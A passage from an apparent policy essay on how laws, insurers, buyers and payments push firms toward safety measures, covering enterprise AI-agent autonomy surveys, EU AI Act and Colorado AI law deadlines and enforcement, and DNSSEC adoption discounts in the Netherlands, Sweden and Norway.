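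Firms' own accidents had not made them more cautious in July. According to the headline of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, enterprises that had been "burned by a bad eval", meaning a test that passed a faulty agent, were the most likely to remove humans from the process. Perhaps firms with more agents have both more accidents and more automation. But if their own failures didn't make firms more cautious, it would be a little surprising if a few weeks of news about other companies did.

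The change may also be mostly in firms' plans. August's 56% consists of 32% that already allow unreviewed changes and 24% that are working towards it, and a firm can drop a plan faster than it can add human approval to a running system. Other surveys showed no sign of firms pulling back from autonomy. Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), published in early August, reports that 59.5% of 200 senior leaders already had agents running autonomously in production. Caylent helps companies run their software on Amazon's cloud and sells services for this kind of automation. Its figure may also include agents that run autonomously but aren't allowed to change the system they run on.

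If VentureBeat recorded when people answered its July survey, it could use those answers to test the incident explanation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. If the news made firms more cautious, people who answered after that date should have been less willing to do without human review than those who answered before it. Surveying the same people again in a few months would be a better test, because a change in their answers couldn't come from a change in who was answering.

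## What happened when laws, insurers and buyers pushed adoption

Outsiders can push firms towards a safety measure by requiring it, paying for it or refusing to deal with firms that lack it. The European Union and Colorado passed broad laws for AI deployers, then changed them before the main duties began. The effect of paying is easier to measure in internet security, where registries have given discounts for a protective measure for more than a decade.

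### The EU's duties for deployers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act applies to firms that use *high-risk* systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, education and credit assessment. Among other things, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- give human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
- monitor the system and report serious problems
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
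- tell workers and other affected people that it uses the system

A travel agency's booking chatbot would normally fall outside these duties, but software that ranks its job applicants would fall inside.

The provider writes the instructions, so it could push safety work onto deployers by making the instructions demanding. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a safety floor that applies only to the deployer can backfire in this way. The AI Act also sets duties for providers of high-risk systems, which should limit the problem, as adding a floor for the provider did in their example.

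The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to begin. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a Slovenian regulator's summary, gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

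The delay also gives firms longer to qualify for an exemption. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2027 and keep it for years without taking on the new duties. The employer would also have a reason to refuse a major update, even one that made the software safer.

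According to AKOS, providers whose image, audio, video or text generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to meet a postponed duty to put machine-readable marks on their output. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 image generators when marking was still voluntary and found such marks on 38% of them. Repeating the test on the same generators in 2027 would show how many firms had been waiting for the law.

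### Colorado's law for deployers

Colorado's governor signed an AI law in May 2024 while asking the legislature to revisit it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Two years of argument followed, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law before it had taken effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a law firm's guide, compares the two versions:

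| | 2024 act (never took effect) | 2026 act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the system | None |
| Internal work | Run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year | Keep records for three years |
| When something goes wrong | Report it to the attorney general within 90 days | Explain an unfavourable decision to the person within 30 days |
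| Human involvement | Not the main focus | Offer human review on request, where commercially reasonable |
| Following a recognised safety framework | Part of a legal defence | No legal advantage |

The 2026 act covers systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. It has no exemption for small firms (National Law Review, *Colorado’s SB 26-189*, 2026), and a violation can cost up to $20,000. The act would apply if the travel agency used AI to reject a job applicant, but not if its chatbot misquoted a fare. A separate Colorado act sets rules for public-facing chatbots, mainly on disclosure, the protection of minors and prohibited content.

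The act's human review differs from the approval requests in Anthropic's coding assistant. The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, and must not simply defer to the system. Review also happens only after someone objects. If an employer rejects 1,000 applicants and 20 ask for a review, it pays for 20 reviews, and each reviewer knows that the applicant disputes the result. Knowing this probably makes reviewers check more carefully than someone approving the fiftieth routine request in a row. However, the other 980 applicants get no review, and some may have had equally good reasons to complain.

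In Colorado, a firm can refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the state's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, list the factors to consider, including the cost of the review, the availability of qualified staff and the possible harm to the consumer. A firm that refuses must support its decision with specific evidence, and would find it hard to justify refusing merely because the review costs more than the firm itself gains.

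The October draft of Colorado's AI rules also addresses a weakness in New York City's Local Law 144, which lets each employer judge whether its hiring tool carries enough weight for the law to cover it. Under the draft, if a manager sees a tool's score and makes a decision that matches it, the law presumes that the tool influenced the decision. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* explains that this applies even if the manager also interviews every candidate. An employer could perhaps avoid the presumption by having managers decide before they see the score, which would be a real safety measure because it would prevent them from deferring to the tool.

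The presumption was one of the main points of dispute at the state's October hearing, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Some speakers wanted the law to apply only where the decision-maker relied on the tool.

Colorado also limits how firms can shift responsibility by contract. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what its limits are and how to review its decisions. If a system contributes to illegal discrimination, each party is liable in proportion to its fault, and the law voids any contract term that protects a party from the cost of its own discrimination. A large provider therefore can't use its standard terms to make a small employer pay for the provider's mistakes. This matters most for firms that can't negotiate, and Tsoy's result about liability doesn't cover those firms.

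Illinois also has a law on AI in employment, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker, a commercial service.

### How firmly Colorado will enforce it

Only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 act, and the office must normally notify a firm and give it 60 days to fix the problem before suing. A firm may therefore pay no fine for a first violation, however large the maximum fine.

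Firms that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly get no chance to fix the problem first, so deliberately waiting for a notice is risky. But the state would have to show that the firm knew. The right to fix a problem first expires at the start of 2030, which gives firms a stronger reason to comply from then on.

The attorney general has said that enforcement will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this gives firms nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber asked for twelve months to comply after the final rules, or at least for staged deadlines. It also asked the state to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations to exclude isolated errors.

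A lawsuit has weakened enforcement further. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Under a court order that both sides requested, the attorney general will not pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. Firms will not face enforcement for those violations later, either. According to Jones Walker, the order also covers the replacement act.

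As of 27 November 2026, the department had adopted the rules but was waiting for the attorney general's formal opinion on them, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The rules become final 20 days after publication. xAI had 28 days from the rules' final adoption to ask the court to block the law, and it might not do so. The law's duties still begin on 1 January 2027, and people can still bring discrimination claims under other laws.

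### What moving a deadline teaches firms

The duty to complete impact assessments under Colorado's 2024 act never came into force. A firm that had already finished one could have saved money by waiting, though Jones Walker says the work is still useful for managing risk.

Suppose preparing early costs 10 and rushing once the rule is certain costs 14. If there is a 10% chance that the government will drop the rule, waiting costs 12.6 on average, so preparing early is cheaper. If the chance is 50%, waiting costs only 7 on average, and preparing early is cheaper only if rushing costs more than twice as much. Any benefit the firm itself gets from the measure would make early preparation more attractive, but for many safety measures that benefit is small.

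A postponed deadline could affect later laws too. If firms copy the ones that did better, they will copy those that waited, and fewer will be prepared for the next deadline. Legislators may then hear that industry isn't ready, which is an argument for another delay. A postponement can still be right if the original rule was badly designed or the detailed guidance isn't finished.

Comparing firms before and after the delay would give better evidence. A researcher could ask European employers each quarter how many people they had trained to oversee their hiring software. If the number stopped growing in the summer of 2026, the delay would be a likely cause. If it kept growing, employers probably had their own reasons to provide oversight.

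### Paying for security: the DNSSEC discounts

The *Domain Name System* (DNS) turns the name of a travel agency's website into the address of the computer that hosts it. An attacker who fakes a DNS entry can send the agency's customers to a counterfeit site. *DNSSEC*, an extension to DNS, adds digital signatures that let a visitor's internet provider check that an entry is genuine.

It takes three steps:

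1. The company that runs the agency's DNS entry, called the *operator*, creates keys and signs the entry.
2. The *registry*, which keeps the list of all names with an ending such as .nl, publishes a fingerprint of the operator's key.
3. The visitor's internet provider checks the signature.

If any step is missing, the visitor gets no protection. A presentation by SIDN, the Dutch registry, describes the resulting deadlock, in which internet providers will not check signatures until many names have them, and operators see no point in signing until providers check. This resembles the tipping market. The operator also pays for signing, while visitors get most of the benefit.

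The registry has a stronger reason to act than any single operator, because attacks on any .nl name could damage its reputation.

SIDN and the Swedish registry therefore offered discounts to registrars, the companies that sell names to the public and often operate them too. *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (Chung et al., 2017) reports that a Dutch registrar saved €0.28 a year for each correctly signed name. That is about 8% of the €3.40 wholesale price given in *Incentivizing the adoption of (new) standards* (Wullink, 2019). A Swedish registrar saved 10 kronor, or about $1.10.

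The size of the discount mattered. CircleID's *Slowly Cracking the DNSSEC Code at ICANN 43* (2012) reports the Swedish registry's account that a 2.5% discount had almost no effect, but that a later 5% discount raised the number of signed names from 4,000 to 172,000 almost at once. One likely reason is that operators have to pay to set up signing first, so a discount that doesn't cover that cost changes nothing. The larger discount also applied only to names signed by the end of the year, which would have encouraged operators to act quickly.

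*DNSSEC Operational Practices* (Van Rijswijk-Deij, 2018) presents measurements from 31 July 2017. Large operators here are those that together run about 80% of the domain names with each ending.

| Ending | Discount | All names signed | Large operators | Small operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .nl (Netherlands) | Yes | 52.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% |
| .se (Sweden) | Yes | 51.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |
| .com | No | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
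| .net | No | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| .org | No | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

A payment per domain name favours large operators. An operator with 300,000 names would save €84,000 a year in the Netherlands, while one with 1,000 would save €280, which wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time. Large operators weren't keener on signing in general, since they signed no more of their .com names than small ones did.

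Few payments went to operators that would have signed anyway. If the Dutch signing rate would otherwise have matched .com's, about 98% of the signed names were signed because of the payments.

Registries that offered discounts also promoted DNSSEC in other ways, so the comparison between countries isn't a controlled experiment. Stronger evidence comes from how single companies treated different domain endings. Chung and colleagues found that Loopia, a Swedish registrar, automatically signed the names it operated but had the fingerprint published only for .se names. When the researchers bought a .com name from Loopia, it skipped that step. It was able to do it, because it completed the step on request when they ran the name on their own server. KPN, a Dutch company, likewise had the fingerprint published only for .nl names. Both companies did most of the work for other endings but skipped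 the step that made it useful, which suggests that they completed the process for .se and .nl because of the discounts.

Other operators also signed domain names that earned no discount. By the end of 2016, the Dutch company Antagonist had fully signed 95.4% of its .nl names and 52.7% of its .com, .net and .org names. It had switched to a different supplier for those three endings in order to support DNSSEC. In van Rijswijk-Deij's data, operators with many signed names in the Netherlands and Sweden accounted for more than a third of all signed .com, .net and .org names, but about half of these lacked the published fingerprint that signing needs to protect anyone.

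### What the discounts bought

SIDN's research team, SIDN Labs, was aware of the risk and listed "Money might outweigh quality" among the threats in a presentation (SIDN Labs, 2016). The registries did some quality checks, testing every signed name daily, and registrars with too many errors could lose future discounts.

Van Rijswijk-Deij and his colleagues checked the signed names against the security guidelines of the US standards agency NIST. Most operators signed a name's entries with a fairly short key, which is acceptable under the guidelines only if they replace it every 90 days.

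| Signed names that followed the guidelines on | .nl, large operators | .nl, small operators | .se, large operators | .se, small operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of key | 76.6% | 87.4% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Length of the signing key | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Replacing the signing key on time | 8.2% | 39.4% | 6.2% | 43.0% |

Large operators mostly did well on settings they could choose once, but did badly on recurring work. Most of the names that failed the last test had kept the same signing key throughout the study, which lasted 14 to 18 months. The discount did not require replacing keys.

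This is proxy compliance, but the operators also had a legitimate reason for it. A mistake while replacing a key can make a website unreachable for everyone whose provider checks signatures. That happened to NASA's website in 2012, and some of the affected users blamed their internet provider.

The scheme had some success despite the poor quality. The two tables together show that about 4.8% of all .nl names were signed and had their keys replaced on time, six times the share of .com names that were signed at all. A name with an old key is also safer than an unsigned one, because an attacker would first have to break the key.

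Faulty signing did more damage, because it gave internet providers a reason not to check signatures. The Register's *Dutch name authority* (2018) quotes the Dutch DNSSEC partnership as saying that errors were an important obstacle in 2013 and 2014, and that early mass signing had held back checking. By 2017, the faulty names were no longer a problem, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC Inventory, February 2017* (2017). KPN later turned on checking for all its broadband and mobile customers at once, a group SIDN estimated at 30% to 40% of Dutch internet users.

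The quality of signing seems to have improved since then. Thomas Ido examined 100,000 randomly chosen signed .se names for a 2023 thesis. *Mapping the DNSSEC Quality of DNSSEC Secured .se Domains*, his summary for the Swedish registry Internetstiftelsen, reports that 99.9% used a recommended type of key and 99.4% had correct signatures. About 98% of keys of the most common older type were the longer kind, which needs replacing less often. The summary doesn't report whether operators replaced their keys, so the weakness found in 2017 may remain.

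Van Rijswijk-Deij proposed changing the technology instead of policing the operators. Newer keys are shorter and much harder to break, and by current estimates they can stay in place for decades. An equivalent for AI would be a filter that the supplier updates automatically, so a travel agency can't fall behind on maintenance.

### When the payments stopped

Norway's domain registry offered its main discount for DNSSEC-signed names, 10% of the fee, for only two years. SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* quotes the registry's chief executive, Hilde Thunem, as saying that registrars signed a large share of names within months and that the share then held steady. The share was 58% in late 2018, about a year after the registry paid a last one-off 3 kroner per name.

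A simpler explanation for this than the tipping market is that once an operator has automated signing, continuing costs almost nothing and stopping takes effort. The same would probably be true of an AI filter that an agency has already built into its chatbot. Human approval costs wages every month, so firms would be much more likely to drop it when the payments ended.

The discount was also only part of Norway's programme. The registry paid for a two-day training course, added DNSSEC to the free software it gave registrars, and changed its contract so that they could sign names without asking each owner. The registry has no figures for what the discount would have achieved alone. The training and software were probably more useful to small registrars than a few kroner per name, but they don't seem to have reached many small registrars, since ten registrars held 98.4% of the signed names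 in September 2018.

SIDN has kept its discount for DNSSEC and added discounts for other security standards. A February 2026 copy of *SIDN Incentives*, a guide by the registrar Realtime Register, still lists the DNSSEC discount.

### Insurers and buyers

An insurer that charges less for a monitored chatbot must decide what to check, as a registry must. A registry loses nothing directly if an operator never replaces its keys, but an insurer pays for the accidents if a client's monitoring doesn't work. The insurer therefore has a reason to look beyond the policy document.

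An insurer gains from a safety measure only if it reduces the claims the insurer has to pay. If most passengers who get bad advice about bereavement fares never claim, a filter that prevents the advice would save the insurer almost nothing. A discount based on expected claims would then be tiny, and the insurer would lose money by offering more unless the filter also prevented bigger claims.

Registries can also test every domain name from outside, daily and at almost no cost. An insurer can't see whether a travel agency's filter is running, but it could send the chatbot a few forbidden refund requests each week and make the discount depend on the results. A fixed contribution towards the set-up cost would attract small agencies better than a payment per conversation.

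Buyers can push adoption by leaving a supplier that lacks the measure, as Antagonist did, or by choosing the safer product when a supplier offers both. Price strongly affects that choice. Chung and colleagues compared two registrars that let customers turn on DNSSEC themselves. OVH offered it free, and 25.9% of its .com, .net and .org names had it. GoDaddy charged $35 a year, and only 0.02% of its names had it. The two companies may attract different customers, but a gap that wide suggests that few people will pay separately for a protection that mostly helps others.

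About three-quarters of OVH's domain names lacked DNSSEC even when it was free. An administrator at one registrar blamed the purchase page, which listed the free option among paid ones, and customers' mistaken belief that DNSSEC causes problems. Nine of the ten registrars with the most signed .com, .net and .org names signed them by default. A corporate client that wants human approval of refunds would therefore do better to write it into the contract as the normal procedure than to ask for it as an option.

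Public bodies can apply a requirement to many organisations at once. The Dutch government tells its organisations to adopt DNSSEC or explain why they haven't, and applies this to purchasing and audits as well as technical design. A relatively large share of them sign their domain names, but they also tend to avoid risk, so some would probably have signed without the policy.
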